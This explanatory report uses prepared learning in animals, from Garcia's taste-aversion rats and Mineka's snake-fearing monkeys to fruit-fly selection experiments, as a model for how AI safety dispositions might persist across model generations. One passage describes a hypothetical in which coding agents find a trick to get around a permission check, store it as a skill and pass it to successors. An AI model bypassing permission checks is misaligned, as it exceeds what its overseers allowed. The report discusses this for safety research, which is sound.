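# Prepared Learning and Innate Bias as a Model for Safety Constraints That Survive AI Succession

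## What do prepared learning, innate bias and AI succession mean?

Prepared learning is learning that comes more easily for some pairings of cue and consequence than for others because of a species' evolutionary history. The best-known example is the fear of snakes in rhesus monkeys. Laboratory-raised monkeys that have never encountered a snake will usually reach over a rubber one to get food. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, showed such monkeys videotapes of another monkey in terror, edited so that the same terror seemed to be a reaction to toy snakes for some viewers and to artificial flowers for others. After twelve sessions, the snake group was afraid of toy snakes, but the flower group still reached over flowers about as readily as over a block of wood. In later experiments, which had no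 flower condition, Mineka and Cook found significant fear of snakes after one session.

These monkeys inherit whatever makes one fear easy to acquire and the other hard, not the fear itself. What has kept that tendency in place over so many generations? Could something similar preserve a safety disposition in AI, where models now help to make their successors? If a model that is honest and refuses to help with serious harm takes part in training its successor, it is not obvious that the successor will be honest too, let alone the tenth model after that.

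### Evolution and conditioning

Evolution by natural selection needs heritable variation, which means that individuals differ and offspring resemble their parents in those differences. Mutation, a random change in the genetic material, supplies new variants. Selection occurs when a variant's effects cause its carriers to leave more offspring. A monkey that learns to fear snakes after seeing another monkey frightened by one once is more likely to survive and breed than a monkey that needs to see it ten times. If the difference is partly genetic, quick learners become more common.

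Genetic drift is change by chance. If a landslide kills half of a small troop, including most of its quick learners, slow learning becomes more common even though it has no advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, a difference in how fast variants reproduce does not establish whether the variation caused that difference, so counting offspring cannot distinguish drift from selection. When an inherited disposition disappears, it is similarly uncertain whether it had become a burden or was lost by chance once nothing was maintaining it.

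Conditioning, by contrast, happens within an animal's lifetime. An experimenter repeatedly pairs a neutral cue, such as a tone, with something unpleasant, such as a mild shock, until the animal responds to the tone alone. In the monkeys' case, another animal's visible fear replaces the shock, and psychologists call this observational conditioning.

In conditioning, extinction is the fading of a learned response when its cue keeps appearing without the consequence, such as a shock. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory, wrongly predicts that extinction erases what the animal learned. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes several ways in which the response returns: after a wait (spontaneous recovery), after a new encounter with the shock alone (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response (renewal). The usual explanation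 is that the animal forms a new memory, roughly "this cue is harmless now", which competes with the old one. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* gives the same explanation for people. A learned response may therefore remain even after the animal or person stops showing it.

### Between a reflex and open-ended learning

Many animals are born with reflexes they never had to learn, such as pulling a limb away from pain or blinking at a puff of air. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* treats these reflexes as the product of a kind of learning that happened through natural selection over many generations, as ancestors with the reflex survived more often than those without it.

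The other extreme would be an animal that can learn anything about anything. Ivan Pavlov and Edward Thorndike, who founded the experimental study of learning, assumed something close to this. Under their assumption, which psychologists now call the equipotentiality premise, an animal will connect any cue with any consequence about equally easily, as long as the cues are equally noticeable and the consequences equally strong.

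Martin Seligman, the psychologist who proposed the idea of preparedness in 1970, recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Seligman, 1980) that he ate steak with sauce béarnaise one evening in 1966 and vomited about six hours later. From then on the sauce tasted foul to him but the steak did not, and neither the delay nor the selectivity fitted what he knew of conditioning. He found out that a stomach flu was going around, so he knew the sauce hadn't made him ill, but the aversion was still there 13 years later. Within weeks of the dinner, John Garcia published a laboratory version, in which rats were exposed to a light, a noise and a taste together and then X-rayed, and learned to avoid only the taste. Seligman concluded that evolution prepares a species for some associations, leaves it unprepared for others, and makes it contraprepared for still others, which it learns with great difficulty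 or not at all.

An experimenter needs more than a difference in learning speed to show that an association is prepared, because snakes might just be more striking than flowers. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) sets out three requirements. Snakes must be a better cue for fear than flowers. Flowers must work as a cue for something else, such as food, because otherwise they may be a poor cue for any purpose. And snakes must not be the better cue in that other task too, because then they may be a better cue for everything.

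Prepared learning thus falls between a reflex and open-ended learning, and it varies by degree. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, describe it as an "evolutionary prior". A prior is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. In their simulations, each agent adds an inherited value for an option to the value it has learned from experience, and the sum sets how likely it is to choose that option. The inherited value biases the choice, but enough experience can override it. This is a bias in what the agent does, not in how fast it learns, so it captures only part of what happens with the monkeys. Ohman and Mineka argue that evolution would produce only a bias because, although genes can handle threats that stay the same for ages, such as choking, fast learning copes better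 with predators that come and go.

### What "innate" can mean

Whether the monkeys' readiness is innate depends on what "innate" means, and scientists have never agreed on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), early twentieth-century psychologists' counts of human instincts ranged from two to 110. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined 26 candidate definitions and found a problem with every one. For example, defining "innate" as "genetically influenced" makes every trait innate, while "genetically determined" makes none innate, because no trait develops from genes alone. They kept eight candidates as scientifically useful, but even these classify the same traits differently.

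Three senses do most of the work in arguments about behaviour. A trait may be unlearned. It may be species-typical, meaning that normal members of the species have it. Or it may be canalised: development has evolved buffers, so that the trait appears despite genetic or environmental disturbance. It is tempting to treat these as one property, and ospreys show why that is a mistake. Catching fish is typical of the species, yet each bird acquires the skill through long practice. Mameli and Bateson also separate buffering while a trait develops from buffering once it is in place, and their verdicts on five traits scatter widely:

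| Trait | Buffered against the environment during development | Buffered against it afterwards | Species-typical | Genetically based adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human infant's smile | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Queen bee's reproductive behaviour | To some extent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Osprey's fish-catching (learned) | To some extent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that water is a liquid (learned) | Not really | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
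| Phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder | No | No | No | No |

Most people would call the genetic disorder in the bottom row innate, yet it meets none of the criteria. The smile appears reliably at five or six weeks and social life then reshapes it, so a trait can be hard to prevent and easy to change. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* concludes that it is "highly unreliable" to reason from "this is an adaptation" to "this is innate" to "this does not depend on learning".

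Some philosophers would drop the word "innate" altogether, but a narrower use is enough here. From here on, an innate bias is a tendency that is present before the relevant experience and shapes what an animal attends to, learns or does. This is closest to "unlearned", but it is always relative to a particular experience, and it applies whether or not the trait is species-typical or canalised. For example, chicks have a bias that is innate relative to seeing faces. Versace and Vallortigara (2015) report in *Origins of Knowledge* that newly hatched chicks which have never seen a face prefer to approach face-like patterns.

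Calling a bias innate requires specifying carefully which experience it precedes. Mallard ducklings prefer the adult call of their species before they hear their mother, but that preference depends partly on their having heard their own, rather different, calls while still in the egg. The laboratory monkeys' bias is innate relative to meeting snakes. It seems to be a bias in learning, since they showed no particular fear of the toy snakes before they saw the tapes.

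### AI models and their successors

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text, making each piece that actually came next a little more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including vile text.

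Developers then train the model further. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person, program or other model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

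Succession is the replacement of one AI model by a later one. In this report, the earlier model also helps make the later one, for instance by writing its training examples or scoring its attempts. A safety disposition is a model's stable tendency to act safely, which includes being honest, refusing to contribute to serious harm, and accepting correction. A model that refuses one request because of how it happened to be worded does not have this disposition.

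The word "innate" needs as much care with models as with ducklings. Everything a model picks up in pretraining is learned, but a tendency left by pretraining is an innate bias relative to fine-tuning, because it is already there when fine-tuning starts and may make some things easy to learn and others hard.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, apply the vocabulary of evolution to AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Candidate changes supply the variation, an evaluator selects among them, and whatever the system stores or passes to a derived model is inherited. The paper describes two hypothetical coding agents, models that write and run software, which both find the same trick for getting around a permission check. One agent retains nothing, while the other saves the trick as a reusable skill and gets high scores with it.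 A later model trained on records of the second agent's work may also learn the trick. This is a thought experiment within a conceptual framework, not evidence that this happens, but it shows where selection enters. If the evaluator rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions, it will keep favouring the trick, and a security check at the selection step could stop it. The parallel with biology is loose in at least one respect, because engineers choose many changes deliberately, whereas mutation is random.

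### Three ways to survive succession

If a model refuses to help someone make a nerve agent, and its successor ten generations later also refuses, the disposition has survived in some sense. But the successor's refusal could have come about in quite different ways.

The behaviour itself may have persisted. In that case, the new model refuses before it receives any safety training of its own, because weights or data inherited from its predecessor already make it refuse. The biological counterpart is an animal that flees a predator the first time it sees one.

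Alternatively, only the readiness to acquire the behaviour has persisted. The new model answers dangerous questions after pretraining, but it learns to refuse them from a few hundred examples, where an unrelated model would need many thousands. Similarly, the laboratory monkeys have no fear of snakes at first, and might well never develop one without seeing another monkey react to a snake with fear.

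It is also possible that nothing in the model has persisted and the same pressure recreates the disposition each time. For example, the developer runs the same safety training on every new model, and each one learns to refuse. The ducklings' recognition of the adult call is partly like this, because it depends on a sound that each generation of embryos makes anew.

Testing the finished model cannot distinguish these histories, because the model refuses in all of them. To look for persistent behaviour, a developer would have to test the successor before its safety training begins. To test for readiness, the developer would have to give the successor and an unrelated model the same small amount of safety training and compare how much each one's behaviour changes. To see the effect of pressure, the developer would have to leave out the safety training for a generation and check whether the refusals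 disappear. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that finding the same fault in several descendants does not establish that they inherited it, since a shared cause could have produced it in each of them separately. Telling the difference requires records of where the data and the changes came from.

The histories also differ in what would end them. Later training can remove a behaviour. A readiness to learn has no effect in a generation that isn't given the examples. A recurring pressure lasts only while someone keeps applying it, which is harder to count on once the previous model applies part of it.

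## Are people and other animals prepared to learn some fears?

A readiness to learn can be a model for lasting dispositions only if it exists, and psychologists have argued about that since the 1960s. The argument began with John Garcia's experiments on rats, which avoided a taste but not a light or a noise after X-rays or a toxin had made them ill. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave other rats electric shocks instead. These rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off the light and noise whenever they licked it, so all three cues arrived together. When the experimenters later tested the cues separately, the shocked rats avoided the light and noise but not the sweet taste.

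Taste was the better cue for illness but the worse one for shock, so the rats cannot simply have been noticing tastes more than lights. Illness also cannot simply be the stronger punishment, because the rats did not learn to associate it with the light and noise. Several journals still rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and got the same reversal.

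The 1966 experiment had a flaw, however. Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that it had no control groups, so the rats might have avoided the sweet water without connecting it with being ill. Illness could make rats warier of odd tastes in general, and shock could make them warier of lights and noises, which psychologists call sensitisation. In 1981, Miller and Domjan found that shock does make rats avoid unfamiliar lights and noises but not tastes, while illness makes them avoid unfamiliar tastes but not lights and noises. The effect soon passes, and they could not detect it five minutes after a shock or six hours after the injection that made the rats ill.

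Miller and Domjan then ran a version in which sensitisation could not explain the result. Each rat was given one cue, either a light or a taste, followed by either shock or illness. The next day it was given the other punishment without the cue, so that all these rats had experienced both shock and illness and differed only in what had followed the cue. Several days later, the rats almost stopped drinking if the light had come before shock or the taste before illness, even though they had had only one trial. The other two pairings had no detectable effect.

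Adult rats might have learned from experience that stomach trouble follows food. Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested pups one day after birth, replacing the light and noise with the feel of a cardboard floor. The pups avoided the taste after illness and the cardboard after shock. Unlike adults, they learned to avoid the taste only if the illness came immediately, not after a 30-minute delay. Seligman's aversion to béarnaise sauce was selective and formed despite a long delay, but evidently an animal can learn selectively without being able to learn across a long delay. Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen papers have used the full design with both cues and both punishments, about half of them from one laboratory. That is few for a textbook result, but the controls are good.

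### Seligman's four claims about phobias

In 1970, Seligman suggested that the laws of learning might vary along the continuum from prepared to contraprepared associations. The following year, he applied the idea to phobias, which were not much like the fears that psychologists produced in laboratories. *Phobias and Preparedness* (Seligman, 2016, a reprint of the 1971 article) describes prepared fears as having four properties. They can form after a single experience, and they attach to a limited set of objects. They resist extinction, whereas ordinary conditioned fear fades quickly once the shocks stop. They also resist reasoning, so knowing that a spider is harmless does little to reduce a phobia of spiders.

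The objects of phobias seem to fit the theory. Ohman and Mineka cite three studies, covering 206 patients in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland, in which raters judged how dangerous each feared object or situation would have been to people before modern technology. Most of the phobias scored four or five out of five. But these ratings don't establish why people fear those things. Parents warn children about snakes, and stories are full of them, so people might learn the pattern from each other in every generation without any inherited bias.

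### What the monkey films control for

Psychologists give those experiments so much weight mainly because the laboratory-reared monkeys had heard no stories about snakes. The film editing ensured that observers saw exactly the same panic whether the tape showed toy snakes or flowers. Cook and Mineka had found earlier that the more intensely a "model" monkey panicked, the more fear its observers acquired. A monkey that is terrified of snakes will not react the same way to flowers, so with live demonstrations, a weak fear of flowers might merely reflect a weak reaction by the model. Cook and Mineka therefore filmed the models reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited in the smaller toy snakes or the flowers.

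Each tape contained six one-minute scenes of panic, along with short scenes in which the model calmly reached over a wooden block for food. Twenty-two monkeys took part. Before and after the films, the experimenters timed how long each monkey took to reach over the actual toy snakes or flowers for a treat, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing, clutching the cage and retreating to the back of it. Both groups reached quickly at first, so the snake group's later fear came from the films. Movement could not explain the fear, because the snakes were toys. The flowers were more brightly coloured than the snakes, so they were at least as noticeable to a human eye.

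Sensitisation is a possible explanation here too, since watching another monkey panic might make an observer nervous about anything reptilian. In a second experiment, with 20 monkeys, half the observers saw a model panic at a toy crocodile and stay calm with a toy rabbit, and the other half saw the reverse. If seeing panic alone had caused the fear, both groups should have come to fear the crocodile, but only the group that saw the model panic at it did. The results of an earlier experiment with snakes and flowers were slightly less clear. Two of the 13 monkeys that saw a model panic at flowers and stay calm with snakes showed signs of a new fear of snakes.

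In a companion experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did, so the flowers could work as cues. Together, these results meet the three requirements for a prepared association, in animals whose experience the researchers knew almost completely.

The psychologist Graham Davey still objected, because all the panic on the tapes was originally a reaction to snakes. Some monkeys react differently to different predators. If rhesus monkeys do too, the monkeys watching the tapes may have seen what amounted to a snake alarm, which would make no sense next to a flower. Davey thought that even laboratory monkeys could have learned such signals from the adults around them. Ohman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such signals in rhesus monkeys, and that if the signals did exist and determined which fears were easy to learn, this would strengthen the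 evolutionary case. The first reply is better, because an alarm that monkeys learn from their elders would not be evidence for an inherited bias. A film of a monkey panicking at something other than a snake would have answered Davey more directly.

The experiments also cannot show whether fear of snakes is harder to extinguish than other fears, because the monkeys never acquired a fear of flowers that could be extinguished for comparison. In earlier studies the fear of snakes had not weakened after three months, but the monkeys had met no snakes in that time, so this tested memory rather than extinction. It is also unclear what the monkeys were recognising. Rubber toys have no slime, smell or sudden movement, and there is little direct evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys. Cook and Mineka suggested testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, and biologists have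 made this kind of comparison with ground squirrels.

### Öhman's experiments with people

Nobody can ethically give volunteers a phobia, so the human experiments use mild shocks and a more indirect measure. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity slightly better, so a rise in skin conductance indicates that someone is aroused. From the 1970s onwards, the Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and colleagues used this measure to test preparedness. Their standard design, as Ohman and Mineka describe it, works as follows:

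1. The experimenter adjusts the shock for each volunteer until it is uncomfortable but not painful.
2. In the acquisition phase, one group sees pictures of snakes and spiders. A shock follows one kind of picture, say the snakes, and never the other. A second group goes through the same procedure with neutral pictures, such as mushrooms and flowers.
3. In the extinction phase, both groups see their pictures again without any shocks.
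4. In each group, the experimenter subtracts the response to the safe picture from the response to the picture that used to precede a shock, then compares the two differences.

The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between differences:

(snake − spider) − (mushroom − flower)

Shocks may make people jumpier about all unpleasant pictures, an effect called sensitisation. This should affect responses to the snake and the spider about equally, so subtracting the response to the spider removes it. If snakes and spiders are prepared cues for fear, the difference should be above zero.

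Öhman's group found the expected difference, but only during extinction. During acquisition, both groups learned so fast that a difference could hardly show. A simpler experiment in 1975 gave a more striking result. After a single shock, the response to a snake or spider picture lasted through ten trials without shock, while the response to a neutral picture did not last even after five shocks.

To check that snakes were not just better cues for everything, the group ran a version in which the picture signaled a reaction-time task instead of a shock. This time the response to the neutral pictures lasted longer. Critics noted that the volunteers had shown little sign of learning during acquisition, which makes the result an odd basis for a claim about extinction. Ohman and Mineka answer that eight trials may have been too few to show learning, and that the later difference must have come from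 something the volunteers had learned.

The responses may also not be fear, because skin conductance rises with interest and attention as well as with fright. Heart rate is more informative, because it tends to speed up when people defend themselves and slow down when they are only paying attention. E. W. Cook and colleagues (a different Cook from the one in the monkey experiments) found in 1986 that after conditioning, heart rate sped up at snakes and spiders but slowed down at neutral pictures. So the volunteers may have learned something closer to fear with snakes and spiders than with neutral pictures.

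### Ten experiments out of 32

Other laboratories soon reported failing to reproduce Öhman's results. Öhman and Mineka consider most of these failures unconvincing. In one, the volunteers had not reliably learned to expect a shock after either kind of picture, so there was no conditioned response whose persistence could be measured. This is a fair objection to individual studies, but when Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments with 1,887 participants in 2018, they found that conditioned responses to snakes and spiders were significantly more resistant to extinction in only 10. They concluded that preparedness does not explain the origin of specific phobias, and suggested that publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than null ones, might partly explain the early successes.

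Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects to vote counting, which means tallying the studies that did and didn't find an effect. A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real effect. If every study has 30% power, about seven in ten will miss a real effect, so most results should be null. Small studies are especially likely to miss a difference between differences, because it is usually slight and combines the noise of four measurements.

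Del Giudice corrected some errors in the list and reclassified one study as positive, which left 11 significant results out of 26 usable tests. (There are fewer tests than experiments mainly because one test covers six experiments.) Del Giudice then ran a p-curve analysis, which looks only at the significant results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. If there is no effect and nobody has manipulated the data, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05. If there is an effect, they should bunch up near zero. The p-values in this analysis did bunch up near zero, so selective reporting is unlikely to fully explain the significant results.

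However, the effect is probably small. Del Giudice estimates a partial eta squared of .035, which means the effect accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in responses that remains after setting aside the other factors in the experiment. Without the studies from Öhman's own group, the estimate falls to about 1.2%. Even that may be too high, because most of the published figures come from statistically significant tests. An experiment would need between 100 and 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.2% effect, depending on how closely each person's responses to the two pictures are correlated. The median study had 54 people, which gives it a 27% to 54% chance of detecting the effect.

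The dates in Del Giudice's list are less favorable to the theory. All eight usable tests from 1975 to 1981 were significant, compared with three of the 18 published since then. Three is more than the one or so that chance alone would produce, but fewer than the six or seven expected if the effect were real and the studies had 36% power, Del Giudice's middle estimate for the median study. It is also hard to agree on what counts as a success. Ohman and Mineka cite E. W. Cook and colleagues in support of the theory, because Cook's volunteers showed greater resistance to extinction for snakes and spiders when the punishment was a shock, though not when it was a loud noise alone. Del Giudice's list covers all six of Cook's experiments with a single test, which is not significant.

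Responses to snakes and spiders probably last slightly longer, but the early experiments seem to have greatly exaggerated the difference. Del Giudice accepts that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias and calls the evidence "far from conclusive". One or two large studies, with the analysis fixed in advance, could largely settle the matter.

### Evolution, expectation or attention?

Even a solid result with human volunteers would not show where the bias comes from. Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, argues that people already expect bad things to follow snakes before the experiment starts, and that this expectation makes the association easy to form and hard to lose. The expectation depends on how dangerous people think the animal is, how similar it seems to the unpleasant outcome, and how much they feared it beforehand. Culture and personal experience affect all of these.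 Davey accepts that evolved predispositions may also exist, but thinks the expectation explains some findings that predispositions cannot.

Such expectations can be strong. In 1989, Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed people 72 pictures of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms, each followed at random by a shock, a tone or nothing. A shock followed a third of the pictures of each kind. People who were already very afraid of the animals greatly overestimated how often shocks followed pictures of them, but they judged the other combinations fairly accurately. Davey's account predicts this, but an evolved association could produce the same false impression.

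Guns are a better test of the two accounts. People know that guns are dangerous, but guns are too recent for evolution to have prepared us to fear them. Conditioning to guns should therefore be as strong as conditioning to snakes if expectation is what matters, and weaker if evolution is. Ohman and Mineka found three experiments that made similar comparisons. In one, responses to snakes and spiders outlasted responses to electrical outlets. In another, responses to snakes outlasted responses to guns, even though the punishment was a loud noise, which goes better with a gun. But in the third, conditioning to a gun pointed at the viewer and paired with a loud noise was about as strong as conditioning to a snake paired with shock.

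Ohman and Mineka attribute the third result mainly to sensitisation. Volunteers reacted strongly to the gun pointed at them before any conditioning, and they still reacted more to it when the noise followed a gun pointed to the side. This explanation is plausible, but Ohman and Mineka also say that a very strong cultural association with danger could give guns the same access to the fear system that snakes have. If that is possible, a strong response to guns is only weak evidence against the evolutionary account, and the comparison is a somewhat less useful test.

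Studies of infants also help separate inheritance from culture, because infants have had little time to learn what other people think of snakes. The developmental psychologists Vanessa LoBue and David Rakison suggest that people mostly inherit a bias in perception. On this view, babies readily notice certain shapes, and fear comes later, when they learn something bad about a thing they already notice. Rakison and Jaime Derringer found that five-month-olds looked longer at a simple drawing of a spider than at a scrambled version of it. Judy DeLoache and LoBue showed babies films of snakes and other animals, and the babies showed no sign of fearing the snakes. But they looked longer at a snake while hearing a frightened voice than while hearing a happy one, and the voice made no such difference with the other animals.

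These findings fit badly with the idea that fear of snakes is inborn, and also with the idea that it comes entirely from culture. They are less helpful for deciding whether the bias is in perception or in learning. A baby who matches snakes with frightened voices seems to be doing more than noticing a shape. And if snakes merely attracted more attention, they should also have been better cues for food, but for the monkeys they were not. Perhaps both biases exist, and perception picks out the snake while a further bias makes it easy to connect with fear.

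Davey's account explains the monkey results least well. A monkey that has never seen or heard about a snake has no obvious reason to expect harm from a rubber one. It might inherit that expectation, but then the two theories are hard to tell apart. In adult humans, however, nobody has cleanly separated what people inherit from what they have heard since childhood.

### How much of Seligman's list survives

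Selectivity has the best support. Experiments that control for sensitisation and for how noticeable the cues are have found it in newborn rats and in monkeys with known histories. The human evidence also supports selectivity, but it would not be convincing without the animal evidence.

The claim that prepared learning is fast also holds up, at least in animals. Rats can learn in one trial, and monkeys' fear of snakes reaches full strength after they watch a frightened monkey for about eight minutes. Human volunteers conditioned with shocks learn quickly whatever the picture shows, so the speed of learning does not reliably distinguish prepared fears from others.

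Prepared fears resist extinction much less than Seligman supposed. Phobias do seem to persist. Steggles, Garner and Morriss (2025), in *Threat Acquisition and Extinction Differences*, reviewed seven studies of people with specific phobias and found strong evidence that they respond more than other people to a threat cue during extinction. But these studies compare people with and without phobias, not fear of snakes with fear of flowers, so the persistence may have more to do with the person than with the object. Evolution can apparently make something very easy to learn without making it much harder to extinguish, which matters for anyone who hopes to use prepared learning as a model for lasting dispositions.

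The evidence on resistance to reasoning is even thinner. The obvious test is to condition people, tell them truthfully that there will be no more shocks, and see whether the response to snakes persists while the response to flowers disappears. Hugdahl and Öhman reported roughly that pattern in 1977. But Del Giudice excludes the study from the count because the data violated the assumptions of the statistical test and the researchers never directly tested whether responses to snakes and spiders differed from responses to neutral pictures. Seligman's continuing dislike of béarnaise sauce is an example of an aversion that persists despite the facts, but it is only one person's experience, and it involves taste and illness, not fear.

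## When does evolution favour a readiness to learn, and how can genes encode it?

If rats and monkeys inherit a readiness to make certain associations, it presumably gave their ancestors an advantage that neither a reflex nor an unbiased ability to learn would have given. The usual explanation for rats, that bad food causes illness and lights do not, is plausible, but such explanations are easy to invent once the result is known. Aimee Dunlap, a biologist, told the University of Missouri–St. Louis that explanations of prepared learning had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". Dunlap and David Stephens, an ecologist, developed a model to predict when a readiness to learn should evolve, then tested it by breeding fruit flies.

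### When following experience pays

Hollis and Guillette (2011), in *Associative Learning in Insects*, explain that the model separates how reliably a fixed behaviour turns out well from how reliably an animal's own experience predicts what will turn out well, two things that people often lump together as "how changeable the environment is".

Suppose that a fly can lay its eggs on oranges or pineapples, and that in any given generation one of the two is bad for eggs. Let *p* be the probability that orange is the better choice, and *q* the probability that a fly's experience indicates the better choice, whichever it is. A fly with an inborn preference for orange is right with probability *p*, and a fly that follows its experience is right with probability *q*. If learning costs nothing, learning wins when

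*q* > *p*

If orange is better 60% of the time and experience is right 90% of the time, about 900 of every 1,000 flies that follow experience choose well, compared with about 600 of every 1,000 that always choose orange. If orange is better 90% of the time and experience is right 60% of the time, these results are reversed. Any drawback of learning, such as the time it takes or the eggs a fly loses while finding out, raises the value of *q* needed for evolution to favour learning.

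In the model, learning does best when the world differs between generations but stays the same for long enough within a lifetime, so the common claim that learning evolves in changing environments is only half right. If nothing ever changes, a fixed preference is always right and learning cannot improve on it. If things change so erratically that yesterday's experience is no guide to today, *q* falls to 50% and learning is no better than chance.

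An animal can also combine an inborn preference with experience, which is closer to the "evolutionary prior" that Lindström and colleagues describe. Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine them, and it can produce either a stubborn animal or one that learns in a single trial, depending on how reliable the preference and the experience have been in the population's history. If orange is better 90% of the time, the odds in its favour start at 9 to 1. An experience that is right 60% of the time should shift the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One bad experience with orange therefore leaves the odds at 6 to 1 in its favour, and the fly should switch only after six independent bad experiences in a row. If orange is instead better 60% of the time and experience is right 90% of the time, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and one bad experience shifts them by a factor of nine, so the fly should switch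 at once.

Prepared learning comes from applying this to several cues at once. If smell reliably indicates which food is bad and colour does not, an animal that learns equally from both will sometimes follow colour when it should follow smell. Selection should make animals quicker to learn about smell and slower to learn about colour.

### Forty generations of fruit flies

Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009, under the name Dunlap-Lehtilä), includes two experiments on this. In the first, flies evolved for 30 generations in environments that differed in both *p* and *q*. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of *p* and *q*, not on either alone. According to Hollis and Guillette's summary, learning evolved only where experience was more reliable than a fixed response.

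Dunlap and Stephens published the second experiment, on prepared learning, in 2014. Flies could lay eggs in two places that differed in colour and smell, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies dislike. Using a procedure developed by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, the experimenters bred from flies that later avoided the kind of site where they had met the quinine. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (Carter, 2016) describes four artificial "worlds" that differed in how reliably colour and smell indicated the quinine. In one, colour always indicated it and smell was only half as reliable. In another, smell was the more reliable cue. Both cues were reliable in the third world, and both were unreliable in the fourth.

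With two sites to choose from, a cue that is right half the time contains no information. A fly in the smell world that learned only about smell could be right every time. Learning about colour as well would lower its accuracy to about 75% if it learned equally from both cues and chose at random whenever they disagreed.

After 40 generations, the experimenters tested how well the flies learned each association. Flies from the smell world had become more sensitive to the pairing of quinine with smell and less sensitive to its pairing with colour. Flies from the colour world showed the reverse. Carter reports that there were ten populations in each world. Genetic drift would have pushed separate populations in different directions, so selection is the better explanation when populations that share a world end up alike.

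The flies' readiness to learn about colour declined within 40 generations in the environment where smell was the reliable cue. Learning about colour led to mistakes there, so selection acted against it rather than merely ceasing to maintain it.

Other insects have responded even faster to selection on learning in general. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports on four lines of parasitic wasps, in which experimenters bred only from females that returned to the background colour on which they had earlier found hosts. Within ten generations, all four lines were significantly better at learning associations, while four control lines showed no consistent change. Populations evidently contain a good deal of heritable variation in learning.

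The fly experiment shows that reliable associations can produce prepared learning, but not that they produced the rat's aversions or the monkey's fear of snakes. Nobody knows how often snakes bit ancestral monkeys, or how well another monkey's alarm predicted a bite. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, acknowledge that comparisons between living species have to assume a lot about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. Researchers also can't move the evolved flies to a new environment to see how long their preparedness lasts, because the populations were lost when the laboratory shut down during the pandemic, according to its page *experimental evolution of cognition*.

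Living species differ roughly as the model would suggest. A nectar-feeding bat should learn places easily because flowers stay where they are, while a bat that hunts moving insects should learn what they look or sound like. Carter describes an experiment in which nectar-feeding *Glossophaga* bats had to learn that one of two very different shapes always provided food. The shapes kept swapping sides, and the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to reach 85% correct because they kept going by location. An insect-eating Natterer's bat, however, accidentally slid into a round white bowl of mealworms and seems to have learned about the bowl immediately. When offered the same bowl empty and an unfamiliar square one full of live mealworms, it attacked the empty one 20 times and the full one twice. Four more Natterer's bats later learned shapes readily too. The bats differ in many ways and were tested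 in different experiments, and Carter would like to see one design applied to many species. The experiments also tested only which cues bats use to find food. Showing preparedness in the strict sense would require testing whether *Glossophaga* is equally bad at learning that a shape means danger.

Hollis and Guillette raise a more general objection. If learning evolved only where the model favours it, some insects should be unable to learn, but researchers keep finding learning wherever they look, even in antlion larvae, which sit in one place and wait for prey. However, the same review lists no studies of mayflies, termites or earwigs. Hollis and Guillette suspect that any nervous system can form associations, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when selection overrides this ability. If they are right, learning did not need to be favoured by selection to appear. This makes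 little difference to prepared learning, because selection can still bias the ability towards some associations and away from others.

### What a genome has room for

It is less obvious how genes could encode such a bias. They could hardly do it by specifying every connection in the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019, and the estimate behind it is simple. A human genome has about three billion letters, each of which is one of four, so it can hold at most about six billion bits of information. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with perhaps a thousand connections each. Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take about 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, could fit its whole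 wiring diagram into its genome with plenty of room to spare.)

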